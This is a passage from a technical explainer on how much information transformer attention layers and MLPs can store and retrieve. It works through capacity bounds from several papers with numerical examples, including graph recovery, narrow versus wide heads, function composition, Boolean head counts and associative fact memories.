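BERT-large, a language model from 2018, seems to show the effect. Its vectors have length 1,024 and most of its training used 128 tokens at a time, so the bottleneck begins above 1,024 / 128 = 8 heads. With the number of parameters held fixed, its F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) on a question-answering benchmark fell from 90.9 with 8 heads to 90.5 with 32.

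That drop is small, and a look-up rarely needs an arbitrary pattern. For example, fetching a position by its number works at any length with queries and keys of two numbers each. A capacity measure therefore has to count pairings between tokens rather than patterns within one prompt.

### Recovering a graph from any context

Adler's task does this with a directed graph, which is a fixed list of relations among m tokens. A context is any selection of these tokens, and for each token in it, the layer must find the others it is related to. If the list contains "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo", then in the context "France, Tokyo, Paris", France must attend to Paris, and the other two tokens must attend to nothing. The layer's size is measured by its total key dimension D_K, the number of heads times the head dimension, which is 8 × 64 = 512 for the 2017 transformer.

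The main version of the model has no softmax and no values. Each head scores every pair of tokens, and the layer keeps each pair's highest score across heads. A pair counts as related if that score exceeds a fixed threshold. A pair's score doesn't depend on the rest of the context, so weights that classify all pairs in the vocabulary correctly also work in every context.

The layer takes the highest of its heads' scores because adding them would make separate heads pointless. The sum equals the score of one wide head whose queries and keys are the separate heads' queries and keys joined end to end.

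### The lower and upper bounds

The lower bound comes from counting. There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different tokens, and the layer must be able to hold any choice of m′ of them. Its query and key matrices have 2 · d_model · D_K weights. If each weight has b usable bits, and we ignore the threshold, there are at most 2^(2b · d_model · D_K) different settings. Every graph needs its own setting, so

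D_K ≥ log₂(number of possible graphs) / (2b · d_model)

The logarithm in this formula grows like m′ log(m²/m′), the number of relations times the bits it takes to single out each one. The required key dimension therefore grows at least like

(m′ / d_model) · log(m²/m′)

Adler also proves this without limiting the precision of the weights. If the weights are bounded and every score clears the threshold by a fixed margin, a small change in the weights can't change the graph, so only finitely many weight settings need to be considered.

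For the upper bound, we first assume that each token has one target and its own coordinate, as in an embedding whose length equals the vocabulary size. Each token gets a random string of +1s and −1s as a signature. Its key is its own signature, and its query is its target's signature. With signatures of length 64, the right pair scores 64, while a wrong pair typically scores around 8 in absolute value. This construction needs one head, and the required signature length grows only with the logarithm of m, as with the random vectors for looking up positions.

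Real embeddings are shorter than the vocabulary, so tokens overlap. The construction multiplies each embedding by the transpose of the embedding matrix, which approximately restores one coordinate per token, and then applies the signatures. The approximation adds noise. To limit it, the construction splits the tokens into blocks of d_model and gives each block its own head. With m/d_model heads and a head dimension proportional to log m, the total comes to

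D_K ∝ (m / d_model) · log m

which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor when each token has one target. The match extends to larger graphs, provided that they are sparse and no token has far more relations than the average.

### An example with 10,000 relations

Suppose there are 10,000 tokens, each with one target that no other token shares, and the vectors have length 512. Without the log factor, the answer would be 10,000/512, or about 19.5. Multiplying by log₂ 10,000, which is about 13.3, gives about 260.

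| Calculation | Total key dimension |
|---|---|
| Relations divided by d_model | 19.5 |
| Counting bound, 1 bit per weight | 144 |
| Counting bound, 16 bits per weight | 9 |
| (m / d_model) · log₂ m | 260 |
| Formula fitted to trained models | 174 to 251 |

The counting bound covers every possible choice of 10,000 pairs, which takes about 147,300 bits to specify. The constructive proof guarantees 260 only up to an unspecified constant. For the last row, I extrapolated a formula that Adler fitted to much smaller vocabularies. The formula gives 174 with natural logarithms and 251 with base 2, but the paper doesn't state which base the fit used.

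By this estimate, the relations would take up between a third and a half of the 512 dimensions available in the 2017 model. A plain table listing each token's target needs 10,000 × 13.3, or about 133,000 bits. The layer would use between 178,000 and 257,000 query-key weights for the same job, so each weight would hold between half and three quarters of a bit. As with memorized facts, attention needs more storage than a table if its weights are 16-bit numbers.

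The log factor depends on how many possible pairs the relations are chosen from. If the 10,000 relations were half of all the ordered pairs among 142 tokens, specifying them would take only about 20,000 bits, or 2 bits each instead of 14.7.

### Why several heads help when there is only one target

In the example, the construction uses about 20 heads to reduce noise, even though every token has a single target. This differs from the usual explanation for multiple heads, which is that a token may need information from several places at once.

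Two random 512-dimensional embeddings have a dot product of about 0.044 in magnitude. So when the construction restores one coordinate per token, each token gets a 1 in its own coordinate and a small error in each of the 9,999 others. The squares of these errors add up to about 19.5, compared with 1 for the token's own coordinate. A head that serves only 512 tokens ignores all but 512 coordinates, which reduces the sum of squared errors to about 1.

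Both the query and the key contain such errors, and the most harmful term in the score multiplies the two. Its typical size is

(tokens served by the head / d_model) · √d_k

whereas the right pair's signal is d_k. One head for all 10,000 tokens has 19.5 times the noise of a head for 512, so its head dimension must be about 19.5², or 381, times as large. Using 20 small heads costs only about 20 times as much as one of them. Up to constants, the single head needs a dimension of 381 × 13.3, or about 5,070. But it can't use more than 512, because its query-key matrix is only 512 × 512.

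Adler notes that this calculation applies to one way of building a head and doesn't rule out a better single-head design. The counting bound is the same for any number of heads, so it isn't a reason to prefer several. The argument for using several heads therefore depends on the solutions that training produces.

### What trained layers could hold

The experiments used between 64 and 512 tokens, with random embeddings of length 16, 32 or 64 that training could not change. Each context had 16 tokens. As D_K increased, the F1 score rose sharply within a narrow range. Defining the threshold as the smallest D_K that reached an average F1 of 0.99 with some number of heads, Adler found

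D_K ≈ 1.19 · (m log m) / d_model

which explains 94% of the variation. Without three cases in which the embeddings were very short for the number of tokens, the factor is 0.97 and the share 99%. (The worked example uses this second fit.)

Layers with one head often failed to reach 0.99 at any size tested. The best number of heads rose roughly in proportion to m/d_model, and the heads were narrow, with a median dimension of 11 at the threshold. For the 10,000 relations, the fitted formula gives about 26 heads of dimension 7 to 10, compared with 8 heads of dimension 64 in the 2017 model. These thresholds also depend on which solutions training reaches, so the true minimum could be lower.

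Another test kept the number of tokens at 128 and gave each token up to 32 targets. The threshold rose with the number of relations. As the graphs became denser, they needed less key dimension per relation than the constructive bound suggests. This agrees with the counting argument, whose log factor at 16 targets per token is log₂(128²/2,048), or 3 bits, compared with log₂ 128, or 7 bits, in the construction.

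Restoring softmax makes the task harder. The construction guarantees the right token a score gap of only about half of √d_k, because attention divides scores by √d_k. The gap has to grow with log m for that token to outweigh the others, so the head dimension has to grow with (log m)². A trained head could instead widen the gap by lengthening its queries, and Adler leaves open whether the extra log factor is necessary. In the experiments, softmax layers needed a larger D_K, and several heads still beat one wherever the embeddings were much shorter than the vocabulary.

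Softmax also makes it hard to indicate that nothing matches. The softmax version adds up the attention weights from all heads and counts a relation as present if the sum exceeds 1/2. With 20 heads and a context of 16 tokens, the 19 heads not responsible for a token would still give every candidate a combined weight of about 19/16, or 1.2, which is well above the threshold. The proof avoids this by requiring contexts that are long compared with the number of heads. Adding a default position, like those many trained heads have, could absorb the unwanted weight.

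Two more tests required an output instead of a yes or no. In one, the layer had to return a vector belonging to the target. With 64 tokens and embeddings of length 16, the error stayed high with a single head, however large D_K was, but fell sharply with four or more heads. With embeddings of length 32, a single head was competitive.

The other test is closer to a language model. It used a full transformer block, including a small MLP, and frozen GPT-2 embeddings for 6,144 common tokens. The model had to learn a fixed successor for each token. Each prompt grouped 32 tokens into 16 pairs and gave a query token. The correct answer was the token paired with the query's successor, so the model needed both the learned successors and the pairs in the prompt. Each pair occupied one position as the sum of its two embeddings, and the model never had to read two pairs at once.

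With several heads, accuracy was close to perfect at a D_K of 512. With one head and a D_K of 256 or more, some runs collapsed to about 0% and the rest stayed near 81%. The collapse suggests that the single head is also hard to train, so lack of capacity may not explain the whole gap. The values also matter, because each position contains both the answer and the successor, and the model still has to tell them apart after reading the right pair. Several heads may help with that step as well as with finding the pair.

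### When narrow heads can't replace a wide one

In *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025) give nearly the opposite advice. They point out that the result of Bhojanapalli and colleagues doesn't show what several narrow heads can compute together. To find out, they chose a task that looks ideally suited to attention. The input is a list of points on a sphere in d dimensions and another point y, and the output is the listed point nearest to y.

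A single head of dimension d can do this for a list of any length. It uses y as the query and the points as both keys and values. Since all the vectors have length 1, the nearest point has the largest dot product with y, and large enough query-key weights make softmax put almost all the attention on that point.

Narrow heads need enormous numbers to match it, even if the list has only two points at right angles to each other. For a sufficiently small error, the number of heads of dimension r must exceed

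C · 2^(d − (r + 1) log₂(2d/r))

where C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. With d = 512 and r = 64, this is C · 2²⁵², whereas the standard layer has 8 heads. "Sufficiently small" means a squared error below a constant divided by d + 1. If we instead fix the error and let d grow, the required number of heads grows only as a power of d/r, though the power becomes larger as the permitted error shrinks. Amsel and colleagues also construct a more complicated target for which the narrow heads need either exponentially many heads or exponentially large output weights, even at a constant error.

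Narrow heads are limited because the layer doesn't add their scores before computing attention weights. A dot product over 512 coordinates is the sum of eight dot products over 64 coordinates each, so eight heads could do the task exactly if the layer added their scores before applying softmax. Instead, each head applies softmax to its own part of the sum, and the layer adds only the results. Softmax's particular formula isn't the cause, since the bound holds for any rule for computing attention weights, as long as each head uses only r numbers per listed point. The bound also holds when the value-output weights have full rank.

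In Adler's task, keeping the heads apart helps because it stops one head's noise from reaching the others. This works because the task can be divided, so one head can handle "France → Paris" and another "Japan → Tokyo". The nearest-point task cannot be divided this way, since every direction matters equally and any point may turn up. The two results therefore favour many narrow heads for arbitrary pairings in a known vocabulary, and one wide head for similarity in all directions.

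Training results match the theory, at least on this task. Amsel and colleagues used 16 random points in 64 dimensions and trained models to find the farthest point from each one, rather than the nearest, because in self-attention the nearest point to any point is itself. With one layer, only heads of dimension 64 learned the task well. Heads of dimension 32 failed even when the layer had 64 times as many parameters as a single full-width head. The theorem gives no useful bound for this case, because its exponent is negative when d = 64 and r = 32. The narrow heads did better with more layers, but the best such model, with five layers, was no more accurate than a one-layer model with a single full-width head. The full-width head had learned almost exactly the solution one would write by hand, a large negative multiple of the identity matrix.

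Additional layers can help in theory too. If a head has dimension 1 and random weights, it picks the right one of two points slightly more than half the time. A second layer can take a majority vote over many such heads, and the number of heads needed grows only as d³ divided by the square of the permitted error. This requires extra coordinates that label the points, and the proof covers only the two-point case. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no fixed-size transformer with narrow heads can pick the right point from lists of every length.

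Amsel and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment in which a 12-layer transformer infers a linear function from examples in its prompt. With vectors of length 48 and the same number of parameters, models with one or two heads did much better than models with 8 or 16. The inputs had 20 dimensions. With one or two heads, each head has 48 or 24 dimensions, enough to cover the inputs, but with 8 heads each has only 6. It's less clear how much of this applies to text. The lower bounds rely on data distributed the same way in every direction, and the paper lists the discrete nature of text as an open question.

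### Plenty of keys, but little freedom to assign them

Strings of 64 signs can distinguish far more than 10,000 tokens, so even a short key has enough possible values. The restriction is on which key and query each token can get. In a plain table, one can write any key in any row without changing the others. In a head, one matrix produces the keys of all tokens and another produces all the queries, so changing either matrix to fit one relation changes the scores of others. This also explains the sharp threshold in the experiments, because a table that is slightly too small loses a few rows, while in a head every relation adds noise to the rest.

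The embeddings can restore the freedom. Suppose each token's embedding contains its own 64-sign signature followed by its target's. The key matrix copies the first half and the query matrix copies the second, so the right pair scores 64. If the threshold is 56, the chance that any of the roughly 100 million wrong pairs reaches it is less than one in 100,000. One head of dimension 64 can therefore hold all 10,000 relations, using embeddings of only 128 numbers.

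This is consistent with the counting argument, which counts only the query-key weights and so assumes that the embeddings are fixed before anyone chooses the relations. Adler writes that the lower bound still applies to learned embeddings, but this is true only if the same embeddings must work for every possible graph. Here the embeddings store the table and the head only copies from it, as in the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues. All heads share the same embeddings, so the method runs out of space quickly. A vector of 512 numbers can hold eight signatures of length 64 (the token's own and one target for each of seven heads), which leaves no room for the token's meaning or position.

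## How much one layer can pass in one step

Once a head has found the right position, it still has to bring something back, and what it brings back is a single vector, however long the prompt is. If this vector has d_h numbers with p bits each, then H heads can add at most

H · d_h · p

bits to one position. For 32 heads of dimension 128 at 16 bits per number, that is 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so the ceiling is equivalent to about 4,200 tokens. The result of an ordinary look-up fits easily. The ceiling matters only when the output at one position depends on a large part of the prompt.

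*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a lower figure. It limits what one layer can read to on the order of H · log₂ L · √d_h bits, where H is the number of heads, L is the context length and d_h is the dimension of each head. Using estimated dimensions for GPT-4o, the paper gets 18,425 bits. The formula gives almost exactly this number for 96 heads of dimension 128 and 128,000 tokens if its unspecified constant is 1. The proof assumes that value vectors are nearly uncorrelated, and the square root comes from an assumption about the effective rank of a head. Guo and colleagues describe the result as consistent with their measurements, not as an unconditional law.

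Models lose track in long permutation puzzles, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% at a depth of 10 moves to 34% at 30. A permutation of 16 elements takes only 44.3 bits, so neither ceiling can explain the drop. The researchers suggest instead that attention spreads out as the chain of reasoning grows, which makes each step less reliable. They modelled this explanation but did not prove it. The spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the fitted growth in error. They attribute the rest to a loss of attention on the relevant tokens, which they didn't measure separately.

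### Asking for several items at once

A query also has a limited size, which restricts what a head can ask for. Sanford and colleagues study this with a task called sparse averaging. The prompt contains N items, each with a vector z_j, and every position i also has a list y_i of q item numbers. The output at position i must be

(1/q) Σ_{j in y_i} z_j

When q = 1, the position selects one item and retrieves that item's vector, which is a plain look-up. When q is larger, the head has to give equal weight to the selected items and almost none to the others.

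The recipe for looking up a position by its number extends to two positions. The score −(j − a)² is highest at position a, and the score −(j − a)²(j − b)² is highest at both a and b. With a = 2 and b = 5, positions 1 to 6 score −16, 0, −4, −4, 0 and −16, so positions 2 and 5 each get about 49% of the weight. Multiplying out the brackets gives terms in j, j², j³ and j⁴, so each key needs four numbers instead of two. Similarly, looking up q items requires 2q numbers per key, regardless of the prompt's length.

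Sanford and colleagues prove that, with unlimited precision, a head dimension proportional to q plus the length of z is enough. Their proof uses the points (j, j², j³, ...), which are the corners of a shape called a cyclic polytope. The coordinates grow quickly, and for ten items out of 1,000 the largest is 10⁶⁰. At realistic precision, they use random binary keys instead, which replaces the q in the required dimension with q log N.

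They also prove that the dimension has to grow with q. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a string of q bits and want to know whether both strings have a 1 in the same place. Bob turns each of his bits into a pair of items. The first item is +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and the second is always −1. Alice lists one item from each pair, the first if her bit in that place is 1 and the second if it is 0. The average of the listed items is −1 if no 1s coincide and at least −1 + 2/q if some do.

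Bob has all the items, so he only needs Alice's query to compute the head's output. The query has m numbers of p bits each, where m is the head dimension. By a classical theorem, Alice and Bob must exchange at least q bits to solve their problem with certainty, so m · p must be at least roughly q. For a head of dimension 64 at 16 bits, m · p is 1,024. The bound doesn't rule out lists of several hundred items, but it also doesn't show that such a head could handle them.

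The task is hard because the list can be any set of q items. By contrast, a head can easily average all the commas in a prompt, since its query only has to specify what commas have in common.

A fully connected network, which takes the whole prompt as one long vector, needs a first hidden layer whose width grows in proportion to N · d, where d is the number of inputs per item. Its first-layer weights are the same whichever items the lists name, so the layer has to pass everything forward. A recurrent network, which reads the prompt one token at a time, needs at least on the order of N bits of memory. Attention avoids both requirements because the items stay in the context table and the head compares them with the query when it reads.

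These results show only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) proves that gradient descent can find them when the position vectors are random, and that the gap to fully connected networks also holds for average inputs. Sanford and colleagues trained a head on lists of three items out of 20, and its attention pattern came to resemble the one in their construction.

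### Several questions, and questions about pairs

A task may also require several unrelated pieces of information at one position. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding the largest and smallest numbers in a prompt. One head can fetch the largest, another the smallest, and the feed-forward layer can add them. For tasks that combine D features of this kind, the paper proves that D heads with two numbers each are enough. Whatever the prompt's length, the number of parameters then grows as a fixed power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

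With s heads, fewer than D, the number of parameters has to grow at least like 1/ε^k, where

k = (T/4 − s − D + 1) / ((n + 1)s + 1) − 1

for heads of dimension n and a prompt of T tokens. Take one head, two features and 1,000 tokens. If the head has two dimensions, k is 61, so an error of 1% would take on the order of 10¹²² parameters. With 64 dimensions, k is only about 2.8, which gives about 300,000, again ignoring constants. A wide head can therefore make up for a missing one at moderate accuracy. If it is wide enough to hold every number in the prompt, it can pass on the whole context table and leave all the work to the feed-forward layer.

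Questions about pairs are harder for one layer. Suppose each position has to report whether its own number and some number in the prompt sum to zero modulo a given M. The position's number determines the partner it needs, so this is a look-up. Sanford and colleagues show that one head of dimension 3 can do it. But if two other numbers must complete the sum, there is no single key to look for. A prompt of 1,000 numbers has about 500,000 pairs, while the context table has only 1,000 rows, one for each number.

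Sanford and colleagues prove that one layer fails at this task unless H · m · p grows at least in proportion to N / log log N. They don't specify the constant, but even if it were 1, the bound would not rule out the layer with 65,536 bits until the input was more than 100,000 tokens long. Two layers can do the task easily if the two other numbers are always neighbours. The first layer adds each pair of neighbours and puts the sum in a separate row, and the second looks up the sum.

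### Two look-ups in a row

In other questions, the result of one look-up is the key for the next. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, give the example of a prompt that names Frédéric Chopin's father and also gives the father's date of birth. To find the birthday of Chopin's father, a model has to find the name first. In general, the prompt lists a function g and a function f, each with n entries, and then a query x. The model has to output f(g(x)) at the position of x. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer can't do this reliably if

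H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where d is the head dimension.

Their proof divides the prompt among three people. Faye has the entries of f, Grace has those of g, and Xavier has the query. As in the comparison of a prompt's two halves, each head's output is a ratio of two sums, to which all three contribute:

(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

Faye can compute her share (the vector F and the number F′) from f and the query. She sends Xavier these d + 1 numbers for each head, and Grace does the same with hers. Xavier can then compute the layer's output.

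Faye doesn't know g(x), so she can't tell which of her n entries Xavier will need, and her message has to preserve all of them. There are nⁿ possible functions f, and identifying one takes n log₂ n bits. If her message is shorter, at least two functions produce the same message. These functions differ in some entry, and if g(x) points to that entry, Xavier must get the answer wrong for one of them.

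For random functions, the probability of an error is at least R / (3n log₂ n), where R is the number of bits by which Faye's message falls short. At 16 bits per number, this gives:

| Layer | Bits Faye can send | Composition fails above | Minimum error with 20,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads of dimension 64 | 8,320 | About 850 entries | 32% |
| 32 heads of dimension 128 | 66,048 | About 5,300 entries | 26% |
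| 96 heads of dimension 128 | 198,144 | About 14,300 entries | 10% |

The lower bound on the error rate never exceeds a third, but the actual rate may be much higher. With the 32-head layer and 20,000 entries, Faye could list only 23% of her entries in full, so Xavier would have to guess in about 77% of cases. A head must also encode its message as a softmax-weighted sum. Peng and colleagues point out that this is a very poor way to pack many values if each must be recoverable, so real layers should fail well before these limits.

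The first function hardly matters in the proof, since Grace can tell Xavier g(x). Peng and colleagues note that the same argument applies to a single look-up if the answer has to appear at a position that doesn't contain the key. For example, a prompt might list birthplaces, end with "where was Einstein born?" and require the answer at the question mark. In the first layer, the vector there contains only the question mark and its position, so the head can't select Einstein's row and would have to retrieve the whole table. The dictionary task that one layer can do differs because its prompt ends with the key itself.

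A second layer solves both problems. In the first layer, the query position reads g(x), and in the second, it uses g(x) to look up f(g(x)). With 20,000 entries, each step passes 14.3 bits, so 29 bits across two layers are enough for a task that one layer can't do even with 66,048 bits. Two ordinary tables also take two reads, unless someone has combined them beforehand. That's impossible here because both tables come with the prompt.

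The model can also write out the intermediate result and then use it as a key. Peng and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently long chains of compositions, one layer needs at least on the order of √(n / (Hdp)) written steps. With the proof's constant of 1/100, however, the bound doesn't require even one step from the 32-head layer until the function has about 650 million entries.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) treats each layer of a deeper model as one round of messages of 2Hdp bits. It proves a lower bound for models with L layers, using a chain of compositions designed for that number of layers, so adding layers moves the limit without removing it.

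### Unlimited precision

All the bounds for composition so far include the number of bits, p. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) shows that composition is still limited with unlimited precision, provided that the MLP after the attention layer is small. Without this condition, the head could pack the whole prompt into the digits of one number, and the MLP could unpack them and compute any function of the prompt.

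The prompt now lists the values φ(1), ..., φ(n) of a single function, and the model has to determine whether φ(φ(1)) equals 1. Kozachinskiy fixes the first entry to some a between 2 and n and allows only 1 or 2 for the other entries, so the model has to determine whether entry a is 1. The other entries affect the output only through d + 1 real numbers, which are their contributions to the numerator and denominator.

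These d + 1 numbers can be treated as the settings of a classifier whose input is a. A classifier's VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which its settings can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. It can't be large if the classifier has few settings and does few arithmetic operations, however many digits the settings have. But the other n − 1 entries can form any pattern of 1s and 2s, so the VC dimension must be at least n − 1. Either the vectors or the MLP must therefore grow at least as fast as some power of n. Unlike the bound with p, this result doesn't give a specific number of entries at which a layer fails.

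Unlimited precision does help with checking whether a string of bits is a palindrome. If a_i and b_i are the bits that have to match, the head can compute a number proportional to

(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂)/10 + (a₃ − b₃)/100 + ...

which is zero only if all the pairs match, and a tiny MLP can check for zero. At limited precision, this takes large vectors, just like the comparison of two halves of a prompt. Long numbers are useful here because the model only has to compare them. Composition requires reading one digit chosen by the rest of the prompt, and a small MLP can't do that.

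### Heads against a truth table

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) studies an attention layer without an MLP and counts only its heads, allowing any head dimension and precision. The prompt consists of n bits and a query token, and the layer has to output one bit. A truth table for this function has 2ⁿ entries.

With 2ⁿ heads, one layer can compute every function of n bits. Each head computes the logical AND of one set of bits, which is 1 only if they are all 1. Before normalization, the query token's attention weights could be e⁻¹⁰ on itself, e⁻²⁰ on each 1 in the set, 1 on each 0 in the set, and almost 0 on all other bits. If all the bits in the set are 1, nearly all the attention stays on the query token and the head outputs about 1. If any bit in the set is 0, nearly all the attention goes to the 0s and the output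 drops below 0.00005. Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of ANDs. For example, exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ and takes three such heads.

For most functions, no other method needs far fewer heads. With a fixed query token, 4n + 2 numbers determine a head's output: an attention weight and an output value for each bit value at each position, and for the query token. Multiplying by the softmax denominators turns the layer's decision for each prompt into the sign of a polynomial in these numbers. A theorem limits how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can produce, and it implies that k heads can compute at most 2^(C·k·n²) different functions, where C is a constant. There are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of n bits, so almost all of them need at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads.

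| Number of bits, n | Entries in the truth table | 2ⁿ/n² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,621 |
| 30 | About 1.07 billion | About 1.19 million |

The second column also gives the number of heads that is always enough. The third gives only an order of magnitude, because the constant is unknown. If the constant were 1, a head could replace at most n² table entries. For n = 20, the 82 numbers that matter in a head would replace at most 400 bits of truth table, or about five bits per number. Even unlimited precision can't raise this limit by more than a constant factor, so for a typical function a layer has no large advantage over a table.

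Functions with a pattern can need far fewer heads. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that computing the parity of n bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd, takes exactly n heads. For ten bits, that is ten heads, compared with 1,023 for the construction with ANDs and 1,024 entries in the truth table. The four-string counter-example to skip-trigrams is parity with two bits, so it takes two heads.

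For two bits, the construction by Rajaraman and colleagues makes the heads respond to the number of 1s as follows:

| Number of 1s | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.250 | −3.875 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.375 | −2.417 | −0.042 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.750 | −1.688 | 0.063 | 0 |

The result is 0 if the sum of the two heads' outputs is positive, and 1 if it is negative. If c is the number of 1s in the input, the softmax denominator grows like c + 1 in head 1 and like c + 2 in head 2, and neither head picks out a particular bit. The two outputs therefore approach zero at different rates as c increases, and their sum changes sign twice. With k heads, the sum can change sign k times, as k-bit parity requires.

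But the construction soon needs very precise arithmetic. For ten bits, the smallest sum is about 0.00000003, while individual heads contribute several hundred thousand. Adding these contributions correctly takes about 45 bits of precision, so this solution wouldn't work in a model with 16-bit numbers. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that limited precision is enough for any function the layer can compute, but the limit they derive grows exponentially with the size of the task.

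Almost all functions need a huge number of heads, but nobody has yet identified a specific function that does. The count applies only to functions stored in the weights. If the prompt contains the truth table, a small layer can look up the right entry, as in the dictionary task.

### A table inside the query-key weights

Usually, attention collects information and the MLP applies logic to it. In *Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention*, Shin and Matzinger (2025) build a layer by hand whose query-key weights apply the logic instead. Each token belongs to one of N grammatical categories. At every position, the layer has to output a number that depends on the categories of the previous and current tokens. A plain look-up table for this task has N² cells.

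Their query-key matrix is this table. Categories and positions have separate coordinates, so the score between two tokens is the cell for their pair of categories. Suppose four tokens have categories 1, 3, 2 and 2, and each cell holds the two-digit number formed from its pair of categories. At the third position, the scores for the first three tokens are 12, 32 and 22. The right answer is 32, the cell for the second token (category 3) and the third (category 2).

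The head now has to select the previous token's score. Its value weights write each token's score into the coordinate for the next position, so 12, 32 and 22 end up in coordinates 2, 3 and 4. The layer then adds 100 to the coordinate of the current position, subtracts 100 from every coordinate and sets negative results to zero. Since the current position is 3, only the 32 remains.

This works because the layer has no softmax. With softmax, the scores 12, 32 and 22 would become weights of nearly 0, 1 and 0, so the head would output a position code rather than the number 32. If another pair had the highest score, the head would read the wrong position.

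Shin and Matzinger also give a version in which the value weights hold the table and the query-key weights only find the previous token. In the example, reading category 3 returns 31, 32, 33 and 34, the answers for all four possible current categories, and the rest of the layer selects 32. They prove that both versions always give the same output, so where a head stores a table is partly a matter of choice, at least without softmax. The version with the table in the value weights should also work with softmax if the score gap is large enough, since it reads only one position.

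If the category information reached the MLP in the ordinary way, as in a third design by Shin and Matzinger, the MLP would need a separate unit for each of the N² pairs. With 50 categories, that would be 2,500 units, whereas one head can hold all 2,500 cells in a 50 × 50 matrix. The matrix has as many entries as the 50-token table, and each can have any value, as in a plain table, but the vectors need a coordinate for every category and every position.

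## Facts stored by attention and an MLP together

The MLP in Shin and Matzinger's third design gives each pair of categories its own unit. Facts can also share units or the cells of one matrix. Sharing takes much less space, but storing one fact can then corrupt another.

### A matrix that stores facts on top of each other

The simplest such store is an associative memory. Each fact has a key vector e and an answer vector u, and the memory is the sum of one outer product per fact:

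W = Σ u eᵀ

The outer product u eᵀ contains every number in u multiplied by every number in e, so each fact spreads over the whole matrix. W stays the same size however many facts it holds, like the weight matrix of a classical Hopfield network, whereas the pattern matrix in Ramsauer and colleagues' continuous Hopfield network gains a column with each pattern. To read a fact, one multiplies W by a key and picks the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) uses the same test to define when an MLP stores a set of facts.

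Suppose the keys for France and Japan are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the answers Paris and Tokyo are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then W has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying W by the key for France gives (1, 0.6), so Paris scores 1 and Tokyo scores 0.6. The 0.6 is interference from the other fact, and it equals the dot product of the two keys. The key for Japan gives Tokyo 1 and Paris 0.6, so the correct answer scores highest for both keys.

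Now add a third fact, Peru → Lima, with (0.8, 0.6) as both its key and its answer. The scores become:

| Key | Paris | Tokyo | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.64 | 1.08 | 1.96 |
| Japan | 1.37 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| Peru | 1.60 | 1.56 | 2.22 |

Every key now returns Lima. In a plain table, adding a row would not have changed the other two. The matrix is large enough for all three facts, since it returns the right answer for each key when its rows are (1, −0.4) and (0, 1). A plain sum of outer products therefore doesn't always make the best use of a matrix.

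### How many facts fit

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, by Eshaan Nichani, Jason D. Lee and Alberto Bietti, works out how many facts the plain sum can hold if the keys and answers are random vectors of d numbers, scaled to length 1. The right answer scores about 1. Each of the other facts typically adds an error of about 1/d to a wrong answer's score. The errors have random signs, so N facts produce a total error of about √N / d, which is about 0.2 for 10,000 facts and d = 512.

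The error stays small as long as N is well below d², so the number of facts can grow in proportion to the number of cells, up to log factors. Storing this many facts requires overlapping keys. Keys at right angles to each other would cause no interference, but only 512 of them fit into 512 dimensions.

The proof requires every key to have a different answer. If K keys share an answer, each of them adds an error of about 1/√d to that answer when another key is read, for a total error of about √(K/d). With only two possible answers, K is about half of N, and the plain sum can fail once N is much larger than d.

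A head's capacity is proportional to its rank. A matrix of rank m can hold on the order of m · d facts, so the value-output weights of a 64-dimensional head in the 2017 model can hold about an eighth as many as a full-rank 512 × 512 matrix. Eight such heads together can hold about as many as the full-rank matrix.

An MLP can reduce interference by applying a non-linear function to the keys. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, the hidden units in effect raise the similarity between two keys to a power, which shrinks partial matches much more than full ones. The three keys in the example have overlaps of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.96. Their eighth powers are about 0.02, 0.17 and 0.72, and the plain sum gets all three capitals right when it uses these values instead. An MLP with m hidden units can hold on the order of m · d facts. It has 2md weights, so it holds about as many facts per weight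 as the single matrix.

Both constructions work with numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with the number of facts, unlike the deep transformers that save parameters by making each parameter very precise. In a test where the correct output for each token was the token itself, trained matrices and trained MLPs both reached the predicted growth.

### Recalling a fact from a noisy prompt

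A transformer also has to find the key. In the task that Nichani and colleagues designed, each prompt contains one subject and one relation, such as "France" and "capital", at random positions among noise tokens. The prompt ends with a special token, where the model must output the answer. The facts never appear in the prompt, so the task requires a fixed table with one entry for each combination of subject and relation, and the context table only supplies the key.

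They prove that one attention layer can do this without an MLP. Each head handles some of the subjects and relations. Its query-key weights make the last position attend to those tokens and ignore the noise. Its value-output weights are an associative memory that returns the sum of all the answers for a subject or relation. "France" returns Paris plus the French president, and "capital" returns Paris plus Tokyo and every other capital. When the layer adds the two results, Paris has a score of about 2 and everything else has at most about 1.

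This works only because Nichani and colleagues assume that no two relations share an answer, which isn't true of Wong's database. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, so her token would return both countries. "born_in" would also return both, because other people were born in Malaysia, and the two countries would tie.

With an MLP, the attention heads only have to copy the subject and the relation. The MLP uses the sum of the subject and relation vectors as a key and returns the matching answer.

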